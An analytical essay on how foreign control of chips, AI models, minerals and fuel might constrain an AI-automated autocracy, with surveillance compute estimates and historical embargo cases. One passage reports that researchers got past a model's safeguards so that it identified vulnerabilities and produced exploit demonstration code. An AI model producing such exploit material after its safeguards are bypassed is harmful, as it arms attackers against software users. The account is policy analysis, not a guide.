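Electricity is the input a state can most easily produce itself. A cluster of 100,000 AI processors needs about 130 to 180 megawatts, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 (cited in Marciniak, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*).

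Power shortages tend to be local. In West London, where data centres had taken up scarce grid capacity, some housing developers learned in 2022 that they might have to wait until 2037 for a connection. An autocrat could ignore planning law and local objections, but he would still need cables, transformers and turbines. If he also imported his fuel, which most Gulf rulers would not need to do, foreigners could threaten to cut it off.

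Robot and drone production depends heavily on China. Chinese companies dominate the market for small drones, and the compact motors in drones and robot joints generally use neodymium magnets, which contain rare earths. Ferrite magnets need no rare earths but are roughly a tenth as strong, so a robot built with them would be heavier or weaker. Most robot and drone batteries need graphite. Makers can synthesise it from petroleum coke, but China's share of battery-grade synthetic graphite is at least 91%, so switching to it does not reduce the dependence on China.

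### The June 2026 cut-off

An episode in June 2026 showed how quickly a supplier state can withdraw an AI model. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then got past Fable's safeguards. They prompted it to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code that showed how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials about the finding, according to International Business Times UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*.

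On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before the company could provide either model to any foreign person, anywhere. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and the order applied even to the company's own foreign employees. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, within hours.

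*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, compared Fable's abilities after the bypass to a cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the bypass narrow and said it had revealed only minor, previously known flaws. The company later tested eight other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If so, the order did little to keep that particular ability from foreigners.

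The legal basis was also new. American officials had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and a bill to extend the law to remote access was still before Congress. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that a worldwide licence requirement covering every foreign person is unprecedented. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but it had taken effect before any court could consider it.

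On 26 June a second letter exempted some trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos, and Anthropic restored access for some American organisations that run critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised the government expanded early access to future models. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request.

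The order also hit allies. The European Union secured an offer of access to Mythos in early June and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. A month before the order, Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, told France's National Assembly that Europe had about two years to build its own AI infrastructure or risk becoming a "vassal state", according to Fortune (2026).

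A cut-off aimed at one dictatorship could be less clumsy. The supplier could close that government's accounts and block connections from its territory, without checking the nationality of every user elsewhere. The government could evade some of these restrictions through front companies, but the millions of requests a day it sends to run its ministries are harder to disguise than a single hacker's use.

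The June order worked so quickly because the models ran on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. An AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. A customer with a copy of the file and the chips to run it doesn't need the developer's ongoing permission, so remote disabling works only while the customer depends on a connection to the supplier.

Manufacturers can build a similar switch into physical goods. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol and found that someone had locked it remotely. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable advanced chipmaking machines in Taiwan if China invaded. A ruler who feared such a switch could keep his robots off foreign networks and try to replace their software. But he would lose the maker's updates and might not find every switch.

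Using such a lever also gives customers a reason to find alternatives. For years, the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own navigation systems. Woodward and Rogoyski expect repeated cut-offs of AI models to speed up a similar search for alternatives. An autocrat has more reason than an ally to start early, because he can expect to be a target.

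### Chip controls and the ways round them

American controls on chips are older than those on models, and less consistent. In October 2022 the United States tightened restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration announced a system that sorted all countries into three tiers. The Trump administration rescinded it that May, before its main obligations took effect. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a rule that moved some chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The bureau's head has since pressed staff to speed up approvals of Nvidia's H200 chips for China, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200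 Exports to China*.

The government also tightened the rules in the same year. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* explains that since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to companies with headquarters in China, even if the chips go to a subsidiary elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security had to remind exporters of this on 31 May 2026. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) argues that American firms may by then have been selling high-end chips to such subsidiaries for over a year. The bureau (2026) did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had. A chip embargo therefore mainly stops a country from adding or replacing chips, while cutting off access to a model can stop work the same day.

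A Chinese company that could not legally buy a leading Nvidia processor could still rent time on one abroad, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 treats such remote access as an export. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule also requires new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with existing business have 90 days to get a licence or cut off access.

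The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, so the rule seems to be having an effect. But AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the firm also estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. By Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for power needs, that would be enough for roughly eight to twelve clusters of 100,000 processors each. American politicians are also examining Megaspeed, a company that reportedly made $12 billion of deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China.

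Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, offer a way round controls on AI models. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. British and American government testers had it attack a simulated corporate network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten. But much of a police state's work is less demanding, such as reading messages, matching records and writing reports, and a slightly older model may be good enough for it.

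A regime that has downloaded such a model can keep it permanently, though future versions may not be free. The regime also needs chips to run the model. At half a byte per parameter, the weights of Kimi K3 fill 1.4 terabytes, about the memory of ten H200 chips. Ten chips are easy to smuggle, but replacing hundreds of thousands of officials would take many copies of the model running at once, and the number of chips needed would rise with the amount of work.

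An automated state would need enough compute to run its models everywhere at once, as well as good models. The evidence behind the common argument that chip controls have failed mostly concerns model quality. The gap between the best American and Chinese models has narrowed from an estimated 12 to 14 months to two or three, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) rejects the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint, because developers adapt their algorithms and the grey market grows faster than the agencies policing it. Dubach gives the United States 74.5% of the world's measured AI computing performance and China 14.1%. Even if these figures miss many hidden Chinese data centres, the gap in the quantity of compute is probably still far wider than the gap in model quality.

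### Can China make its own?

Domestic production is the most complete way round an embargo, and China has gone further with it than any other target of the controls. Huawei designs AI accelerators, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, can make fairly advanced chips without EUV machines. SMIC prints the finest layers in several passes with an older type of machine, which takes longer and spoils more chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

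Even with a working machine, China would still have to make it reliable, build enough copies and produce high-bandwidth memory in large quantities. An automated state could assign AI engineers to these problems and perhaps solve them sooner, but it would still have to build and test the factories. Making advanced chips at home is hardly an option for a country without China's industrial base, and even the United States does not do every step itself.

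### China's hold on everyone else

China is the main target of the chip controls, but it also controls many of the minerals that chips, motors and batteries need. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023. A year later it stopped selling either metal to American buyers, and gallium became much more expensive outside China, as Akimitsu recounts. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them, and within weeks some foreign car factories had to pause production.

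That October, China announced much wider controls, which would have covered some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. The United States had long used a similar method to restrict foreign-made chips. After the two countries' presidents met at the end of the month, China suspended the new measures for a year. The United States in turn put off until 9 November 2026 a rule extending its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms (Federal Register, 2025). China won this concession on export controls largely by threatening to withhold materials that make up a tiny part of the cost of finished goods.

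The mineral chokepoint depends more on refining capacity than on where the ore is. Akimitsu notes that China has 32% of the world's graphite reserves but processes 93% of its graphite, and that it refines 79% of the cobalt with hardly any ore of its own. Western countries process about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Plants that already handle bauxite and zinc could yield five times the current world production of gallium if they added recovery equipment. China's advantage could therefore shrink over several years, but not soon enough to help a factory that runs out of magnets next month.

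An automated regime that built its own robots would need China's permission to import many of the parts. It might get them easily if it had quarrelled with the United States but not with China, but a regime at odds with both would have far fewer suppliers.

### Four countries on a scale of self-sufficiency

Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, propose measuring a country's independence in AI by the share of its computing power that it controls and the share of its leading models that are its own. They compare AI independence with air power, where a country that buys fighter jets but can't build them always relies on a foreign partner. Neither measure covers robots or minerals, and a country could score well on the first with data centres full of imported chips. A scale for automated autocracies should therefore also measure whether the regime could replace its machines if foreigners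 stopped selling to it.

The United States would be among the most self-sufficient countries. It has most of the world's computing power, the largest cloud companies, leading models and plenty of natural gas. But much of its strength depends on allies. An American autocrat who lost the cooperation of Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have trouble replacing his best chips, and he would also need Chinese minerals. Since the United States has its own chip factories and a rare-earth mine, he could probably keep a smaller or less advanced automated state running.

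China has less computing power than the United States but a wider range of the other inputs. It generates more than twice as much electricity, refines most of the critical minerals and makes its own robots, drones and models. Its main weakness is its supply of advanced chips and memory. If every foreign supplier stopped selling to both countries tomorrow, China might well be better prepared, because it has spent years under partial embargo, but the United States would be ahead if its allies kept selling to it.

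A rich Gulf monarchy would rank much lower, because it could fund and power an automated state but could not build one without foreign chips and expertise. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, has produced its own open-weight Falcon models, and is planning a five-gigawatt data-centre campus with the United States. But the chips and much of the expertise are American, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that the terms included limits on cooperation with China. Saudi Arabia's state AI company, HUMAIN, is following a similar path.

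A poor dictatorship would depend most on other countries, importing almost all of its hardware. Software would be its smallest problem. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a state without its own AI industry could run open-weight models on infrastructure it controls for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, which many poor governments could afford if they prioritized it.

Foreign governments would also find it hard to keep chips from such a regime. A ten-megawatt data centre, which might be enough for surveillance in a small country, would use less than 1% of the chips that SemiAnalysis believes have reached China despite export controls. Replacing the regime's police and army would take thousands of robots, which are bulkier than chips, break down and need a steady supply of motors, batteries and spare parts. The country that made the robots would probably have more leverage over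 the regime than the country that designed its chips.

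## How quickly would a cut-off of chips, energy or software weaken it?

If foreigners refused to supply an automated regime, the effect might take anything from an hour to more than a decade, depending on what they withheld. People at home can bring down a regime within days by refusing to work, because nobody can store labour. In March 1920 right-wing soldiers seized Berlin and drove out the German government. Workers began a general strike, senior civil servants refused to obey the new rulers, and the coup, known as the Kapp Putsch, collapsed after about four days. A mutiny can work even faster, but neither a strike nor a mutiny would be much of a threat to an automated regime.

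### Flows and stocks

Some supplies are flows, which are useful only while they keep arriving. Examples are electricity from a neighbour's grid and access to an AI model on a foreign company's servers, which the company can switch off within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Other supplies are stocks the regime already holds, such as chips in its data centres, robots in its barracks or oil in its tanks. An embargo does not remove these stocks, so the regime weakens only as it uses them up or they wear out.

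Fuel stocks run down in weeks or months. Suppose a country stores enough oil for 100 days of normal use and produces 40% of what it normally needs. Under an embargo, it would use up its stocks at 60% of the normal rate, so they would last about 167 days. If the ruler cut national consumption to 40% of normal, domestic production would cover it and the stocks would not shrink. A ruler who doesn't fear his public could make that cut by leaving homes without power while keeping the data centres running.

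Chips last longer because using them doesn't consume them. A few fail each year, and the rest carry on.

### How long would the chips last?

Take a regime that holds *K* chips, needs at least *m* of them to control its population, and can't get any more. If it loses a share *d* of its remaining chips each year, it has about *K*e^(−*dt*) left after *t* years. It reaches its minimum when

*t* = ln(*K*/*m*) / *d*

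where ln is the natural logarithm. A regime with 200,000 chips that needs only 50,000 has four times its minimum, and ln 4 is about 1.39. If it loses 9% a year, it stays above the minimum for about 15 years.

The 9% is a rough figure from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, 58.7% of them from problems with the GPUs, the most common AI accelerators. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) notes that the run used 16,384 GPUs, so the yearly rate was about one GPU problem for every ten GPUs. Counting only the two most common kinds of fault, in the GPUs themselves and in their memory, lowers the rate to about 8%. Both figures probably overstate permanent losses, because a restart can clear some faults.

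Meta later had a lower failure rate on a job with about 32,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day on that job. If each server held eight GPUs, as is common, faults in the GPUs and their memory affected about 3% of GPUs a year. But the paper also reports a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, nearly three times the rate per GPU. If GPU faults made up the same share of those failures, they would again affect about 9% of GPUs a year.

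Other data point to much faster losses. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that 30% of computing hardware fails each year, because GPUs in the Titan supercomputer lasted about 2.8 years on average. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM had hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters, and many failures required repair by the vendor, which a regime under embargo could not get. If the regime could repair nothing itself, the top of IBM's range would mean a *d* of about 60% a year.

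The time until the regime falls below its minimum depends heavily on which rate is right:

| Annual loss rate (*d*) | Starts with twice the minimum | Four times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 46 years | 77 years |
| 9% | 8 years | 15 years | 26 years |
| 30% | 2.3 years | 4.6 years | 7.7 years |
| 60% | 1.2 years | 2.3 years | 3.8 years |

(These are continuous rates, so at 60% the regime has lost about 45% of its chips after one year.)

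Starting with ten times the minimum number of chips, rather than twice, gives the regime only 3.3 times as long, while the plausible loss rates differ by a factor of twenty. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) cites research showing that failure rates varied sevenfold over time even within one cluster of 16,000 GPUs. The longest times in the table are not very reliable, because the formula assumes that old chips fail no more often than new ones.

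A regime would also need spare chips to cover for broken ones. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) projects that large systems need 5% to 20% extra capacity, based on two and a half years of errors on the Delta supercomputer. With 20% extra, the regime in the example would need 60,000 chips instead of 50,000 and last 13 years instead of 15.

Repairs could make a regime's stock of chips last longer. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, drives, network parts and the components that connect devices inside a server caused almost as many interruptions as the GPUs and their memory. A technician or a capable robot could take such parts from one broken server to repair another. But a regime that ran out of these cheaper parts could lose the use of working chips.

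Smuggling could remove the deadline. To stay at its minimum, the regime only has to replace the *d* × *m* chips that fail each year. With a minimum of 50,000 chips and a 9% loss rate, that is 4,500 chips a year, or about half a percent of the restricted chips that SemiAnalysis believes have reached China. An embargo that stops 99% of a large trade could still fail to push the regime below its minimum.

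### How many chips does surveillance need?

Nobody has published a good estimate of *m* for a whole police state, but the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimates the cost of one part, camera surveillance, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. He imagines an AI model that processes one frame every ten seconds from each of 100 million cameras in the United States. If each frame takes 1,000 tokens (the units in which a model handles text and images) and a million tokens cost 10 cents, the bill is about $30 billion a year.

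His figures imply ten billion tokens a second. If one chip could handle 20,000 tokens a second (the real number varies greatly with the model), processing them would take 500,000 chips. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) puts Nvidia's shipments of data-centre GPUs over its last four financial years at roughly 15 to 20 million. A country with a tenth of the population of the United States and as many cameras per person would need about 50,000 chips to watch them all.

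A regime could manage with fewer chips, for example by analysing footage from most cameras only after a simpler program detected movement. But it would also need chips for other work, such as classifying text and mapping social networks. Both are already part of state surveillance systems, according to *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026).

Patel also expects the cost of a given level of AI ability to keep falling tenfold a year. Some of that fall comes from better chips, which the regime couldn't buy, and some from better software, which it might copy or write itself. If each year software improvements alone halved the number of chips it needed and only 9% of its chips failed, its safety margin would grow under the embargo. Its subjects might raise the number of chips it needed by covering their faces or encrypting their messages, but they would have to raise it faster than software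 improvements reduced it.

A regime also has to act on what its surveillance finds, and the robots that do this would probably wear out sooner than the chips, especially if people throw things at them. If a regime had twice as many robots as it needed, lost 30% a year and couldn't replace them, it would have too few after 2.3 years.

### Weaker abroad, secure at home

To police a population that isn't growing, a government needs roughly the same number of cameras and robots each year, but the number of drones its army needs depends on how many the enemy has.

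Suppose the regime loses 9% of its chips a year while its rivals double their compute. Its compute relative to theirs would fall to 46% of its starting level after one year, just under 10% after three years, and 2% after five. The regime with 200,000 chips would still have about 153,000 after three years, three times what it needed for repression.

Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled each year on average between the 2023 and 2026 financial years, rising from $15.0 billion to $193.7 billion, according to *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. Revenue is an imperfect measure of compute, since prices change and newer chips do more for the same money. This growth may also slow.

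Marciniak notes that AI processors lose value quickly because more efficient generations replace them. That matters to an army whose opponent has newer machines, but a five-year-old chip can still match faces as well as it did when new.

Military strength doesn't rise in proportion to compute, so a regime whose compute relative to its rivals fell by 90% would not necessarily lose 90% of its strength. Mountains, a large stock of missiles or nuclear weapons could still protect it. Foreigners with far better AI might also weaken its control at home by breaking into its police systems or helping dissidents hide from them, and it would then need more chips for repression. Without such interference, a chip embargo could within a few years stop a regime from conquering its neighbours, but it seems unlikely to free the regime's subjects.

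### Rhodesia's twenty days of oil

Sanctions weakened white-ruled Rhodesia slowly for ten years and then, for a few weeks, very quickly. After Rhodesia unilaterally declared independence in 1965, Britain called for an oil embargo, and Zambia was the first country to suffer. Rhodesia's prime minister, Ian Smith, cut off the fuel that passed through his country to Zambia. Time magazine reported that Zambian petrol stations closed and drivers got less than a gallon a week. Rhodesia itself could still get oil through South Africa and Mozambique.

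Mozambique closed its border in March 1976, which left Rhodesia heavily dependent on South Africa. At the end of August, South Africa withdrew the helicopter crews and signallers it had lent to Rhodesia's forces (Sebenius 2016). In September it closed its own border while Rhodesia's prime minister, Ian Smith, was in Pretoria for talks, leaving Rhodesia with less than twenty days of oil (Miller 2016, *History lesson*). The South African prime minister, John Vorster, told Smith that economic and military support would end. About six months after saying majority rule would not come for a thousand years, Smith announced on television on 24 September that he accepted it within two years.

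Scarnecchia (2023), in *Liberation Struggles in Southern Africa*, also credits South African help with forcing the concession. Fuel was only one cause, since Smith was also losing ground to guerrillas and the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, had offered terms that protected white property. But without oil, Rhodesia's army would soon have stopped moving, however loyal its soldiers were. The same would be true of a robot army whose generators had only twenty days of fuel.

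The concession came much sooner than the handover of power. Talks in Geneva that autumn soon failed, and Jimmy Carter's election as American president gave Vorster less reason to keep pressing Smith. The parties agreed on a settlement only in December 1979, after three more years of war. The ruler of an automated autocracy in Smith's position might also promise whatever was necessary, then reconsider once he had rebuilt his fuel stocks.

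### North Korea after the Soviet Union

North Korea's government survived the loss of its main patron, the Soviet Union. From 1991 Moscow demanded hard currency for goods it had previously supplied on easy terms, and by 1993 imports from Russia had fallen to about a tenth of their late-1980s level. Factories stood idle for lack of fuel and parts, fertiliser ran short, and a famine followed. In *Famine in North Korea* (2007), Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland estimate that it killed between 600,000 and one million people. Kim Jong Il inherited power from his father during this crisis and kept it until he died in 2011.

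North Korea's tanks and aircraft aged while South Korea grew rich and bought new ones, so the North's conventional forces fell far behind. Its nuclear programme later made up for some of this, and the government kept control at home. That is roughly the pattern the chip calculation predicts, but North Korea relied on human police and soldiers, whom it had to feed before everyone else, and an automated regime would not need even that much food.

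The cut-off was also incomplete, because China kept sending oil and, with some interruptions, food. North Korea is therefore good evidence that a regime can survive a collapse in its supplies, but not that it could survive losing all of them.

### Cuba under the 2026 oil embargo

Cuba produces only 40% of the fuel it needs, according to *Cuba plunged into 3rd nationwide blackout in 2 weeks* (Rodriguez, 2026). Venezuela had been its main oil supplier, but those shipments stopped after American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. On 29 January President Trump signed an order threatening tariffs on any country that sent oil to Cuba. Many people call the measures a blockade, though Just Security, a law and policy website, argues that "embargo" is the better term.

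By late June, only one tanker had arrived in Cuba all year, carrying about 100,000 tonnes of Russian crude, according to Xinhua's *U.S. state secretary is lying in denying fuel blockade against Cuba* (2026). Public transport largely stopped, and officials cancelled tens of thousands of operations. Averre's *Trump's Cuban Revolution is stuck in limbo* (2026) reports that the national grid collapsed partly or completely at least six times between January and September. Some rolling blackouts lasted more than 24 hours.

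The embargo produced some concessions. In March the government confirmed that it was negotiating with Washington and began to let Cubans abroad invest in companies on the island, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's 'Maximum Pressure' Campaign on Cuba, Explained*. By the end of June Cuba had approved a series of free-market reforms, but the talks had stalled, according to ABC News' *Cuban official says talks with the US are at a standstill* (2026). In early November the government was still firmly in power. Its strategy is to wait for the next American administration, according to a CNN report summarised in Rojas (2026), *Cuban Regime Bets on Outlasting Trump While Citizens Struggle to Survive*.

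Money alone couldn't solve the shortage. The military's business conglomerate, GAESA, had as much as $14.5 billion in bank accounts and its own financial institutions, according to leaked documents that the Miami Herald obtained. But few countries would risk American tariffs to sell Cuba oil.

Cuba also shows how cutting off a flow, in this case fuel, can damage a stock, the electricity system. Will Freeman, who had recently visited the island, warned in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Maximum Pressure on Cuba, With Will Freeman* that the system had decayed so far that the lights might stay off even if fuel arrived. A regime that ran on data centres would have more to fear from such a breakdown than Cuba's rulers, whose police can patrol without electricity. The chip calculation assumes a working power supply, without which all 200,000 chips would stop at once.

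The ruler could protect himself by giving his data centres their own generators. A tonne of oil yields roughly four megawatt-hours of electricity in an ordinary power station, so the single Russian cargo could have run a ten-megawatt surveillance data centre for about four and a half years. An oil embargo that ruins the rest of the economy may barely affect the machines that guard the ruler. Robot factories and an army on the move would need far more fuel.

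### When a cut-off provokes an attack

In 1941 Japan responded to an oil cut-off by going to war while its reserves lasted. The United States froze Japanese assets on 26 July, after Japan moved into southern Indochina, and American officials then used the freeze to stop oil exports to Japan, which had bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the emperor that Japan's reserves would last two years, or a year and a half if it went to war. Nineteen weeks after the freeze, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and began its advance towards the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

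The political scientist Dale Copeland built a general theory partly on this case. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), he argues that whether dependence on trade leads to peace or war depends on what leaders expect. Liberals had long argued that trade makes states peaceful because they would lose its benefits in a war, while realists thought that dependence on foreigners makes states insecure and more likely to fight. In Copeland's theory, a dependent state that expects trade to continue has good reason to keep the peace, but one that expects its suppliers to cut it off foresees decline and may decide to fight while it still can.

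An automated regime under a chip embargo would decline especially fast. In the example above, it loses more than half its relative compute in the first year, so a ruler who meant to fight eventually would do better to start soon. By Copeland's reasoning, the embargo is less dangerous if he believes meeting certain terms would restore trade, so the sanctioning states should name terms he could accept and keep to them.

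Japan is an imperfect precedent because it had been fighting in China since 1937 and the embargo was a response to its expansion. Its case is therefore not evidence that an embargo would turn a peaceful ruler into an aggressor. Cuba and North Korea did not start wars when they lost their supplies, perhaps because they had little chance of winning them. The risk of war is greatest when a regime is still strong but expects to become weak.

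An automated regime cut off from chips would have less to gain by seizing chip factories than Japan had by seizing oilfields. Japan could pump the oil itself from the fields it captured. A regime that captured Taiwan's chip factories would still need foreign parts, chemicals and engineers to run them, and the suppliers might disable the machines. It might still attack to stop a rival from pulling further ahead.

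The country that imposes the embargo may also attack. The first Trump administration put five countries under "maximum pressure" sanctions, according to Chatham House's *Do Trump's 'maximum pressure' sanctions inevitably lead to military action?* (2026). The second Trump administration has used force against two of them, Venezuela and Iran.

### When a threat speeds up self-sufficiency

The threat of a cut-off gives a ruler time to prepare for one. In *The Economic Weapon* (2022), the historian Nicholas Mulder argues that the League of Nations' sanctions between the world wars led the states they were meant to restrain to prepare in this way. The League imposed sanctions on Italy in 1935 for invading Ethiopia, but left out oil. Italy finished its conquest and adopted a policy of economic self-sufficiency. Germany saw this, and its Four-Year Plan of 1936 put large sums into synthetic rubber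 and fuel made from coal. Mulder argues that fear of blockade also made conquest more attractive, because foreign land could supply materials that factories could not synthesize.

Hitler wanted war and territory for other reasons, so Germany would have rearmed even without the League. Self-sufficiency was also expensive and incomplete, and Germany still went to war short of oil. Mulder's argument explains how these states prepared for war better than it explains why they fought.

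The easiest way for a regime to prepare for a possible chip embargo is to buy more chips beforehand. At a 9% loss rate, doubling its stock extends its control at home by almost eight years, but delays its decline relative to rivals who double their compute every year by less than eleven months. A long public debate about an embargo would give the regime time to stockpile, which could greatly harm its subjects but do much less harm to its neighbours. An embargo without warning would prevent the stockpiling, but the ruler would suddenly face the prospect of decline, which Copeland thinks can lead to war.

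## Would foreign suppliers and patrons use their hold to protect the population?

An embargo protects the people living under a regime only if someone abroad imposes it for their sake, or wants something else that happens to help them. An automated autocracy that imported its chips, robots or fuel would depend on foreigners much as older regimes depended on soldiers and workers. Perhaps those foreigners could do the restraining that the population no longer can. For that to happen, four things have to be true:

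1. The regime needs something from abroad.
2. Its suppliers can withhold it.
3. The suppliers want the ruler to treat his subjects better, and want this more than the other things he could give them.
4. The ruler believes that they will cut him off if he refuses and keep supplying him if he complies.

Almost any automated state would need foreign hardware, and its suppliers could refuse to sell it more. Remote AI models are even easier to withhold, as the American export order of June 2026 showed. But according to Woodward and Rogoyski, the official worry behind that order was cyber security, not how any government treated its people. The argument that foreign pressure would protect a population is usually weakest in assuming that suppliers would be willing to act on that population's behalf.

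### What outside powers ask for

Bueno de Mesquita and Downs (2006), in *Intervention and Democracy*, explain what outside powers want by their leaders' need to stay in office. A leader who intervenes abroad wants the target country to adopt policies that help him at home, and he favours whatever institutions there will deliver them. These are often not democratic, since an elected government has to please its own voters. The theory therefore predicts that military intervention will usually do little for democracy and often set it back. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs tested this on interventions by democracies, autocracies and the United Nations, comparing each outcome with an estimate of what would have happened without the intervention, and found strong support.

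The coalition model shows why a dictator is a convenient partner. Suppose a foreign government wants a military base that everyone in the host country dislikes as much as losing $20. A dictator with ten essential supporters can compensate them for $200, while a leader who needs a million voters would need $20 million. A ruler with no essential supporters doesn't have to compensate anyone, so the foreign government only has to satisfy him. Automation would therefore make it even cheaper to buy favours from dictatorships, which gives outside powers a reason to preserve them.

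Such a ruler could also risk little by treating the population better in exchange for foreign support. Human-run autocracies lock up critics and close newspapers partly because opponents might overthrow them. With enough loyal machines, a ruler could free the critics and still be safe. He might even let people leave. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 because it was losing workers it needed, and a state run by machines would not need those workers. So a supplier that cared about the population could probably obtain quite a lot for it, but each demand about prisoners would compete with demands the supplier could make about oil, bases or votes at the United Nations.

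West Germany used its influence over East Germany to protect people there. Between 1963 and 1989 it paid East Germany about 3.4 billion marks to release more than 33,000 political prisoners. In 1983 it backed a bank loan of a billion marks, and East Germany then removed the devices that fired automatically at people climbing its border fence. Neither government published a condition linking the two, so it is hard to say how much the loan influenced the removal. West Germans, however, thought of East Germans as fellow citizens and often had relatives among them. Few populations have such ties to voters in the country that supplies their ruler. The payments also made prisoners a source of income, and a ruler who did not need his subjects' labour might well notice their value as hostages.

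Foreign demands about other matters, such as economic policy, can make repression worse. *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (Kaire 2026) says that the United States and international lenders pressed autocracies to open their economies, and that abuses rose afterwards in about half of them. Mexico's presidents, for example, reassured party insiders by cracking down on an opposition they had long tolerated. Automation might spare the population this side effect if it left the ruler with no insiders to reassure.

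### Aid with conditions

During the Cold War, Western donors had trouble making threats to withhold aid believable, even though aid should be the easiest kind of support to make conditional, since withholding it saves the donor money. Dunning (2004), in *Conditioning the Effects of Aid*, argues that the donors' geopolitical aims made their threats less credible, and that their conditions became more effective once the Soviet Union was gone. He found that aid to African countries was associated with greater democracy only in the period after the Cold War.

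*Aid Is Not Oil* (2015) models the donor's choice. A democratic government considers giving aid to a dictatorship in return for a favour. If it makes the deal, its total benefit is

*U* = ω + γθ + *S*(*R* − *A*) − β*F*

Here ω is the value of an ordinary favour, and θ is the extra value of a favour from a strategically important country (γ is 1 for such a country and 0 for any other). *S*(*R* − *A*) is the donor's benefit from what remains of its budget *R* after it spends *A* on aid. *F* is the part of the aid that the dictator can use as he likes, and β measures how much the donor minds that *F* makes democratic change less likely. The donor makes the deal only if *U* is at least *S*(*R*), its benefit from giving no aid.

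When the Cold War ended, most dictators' favours became less valuable to donors, who also came to care more about democracy. The model predicts that donors would then give less aid that props up dictators, except to countries they still badly needed. Data on 129 developing countries from 1973 to 2010 fit this. During the Cold War, countries that got more aid were less likely to rise at least three points in a given year on a democracy scale from −10 to 10. Afterwards that pattern disappeared on average, but there was still evidence of it among the five largest recipients of American military aid each year.

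The donors' behaviour is a plausible explanation for the different effect of aid in those five countries. If the countries were simply unusual in other ways, oil revenue, which no donor controls, might also have had a different effect there, but it didn't. According to the study, these results don't show that aid can bring about democracy. Donors can stop supporting a dictator without knowing how to help establish a better government.

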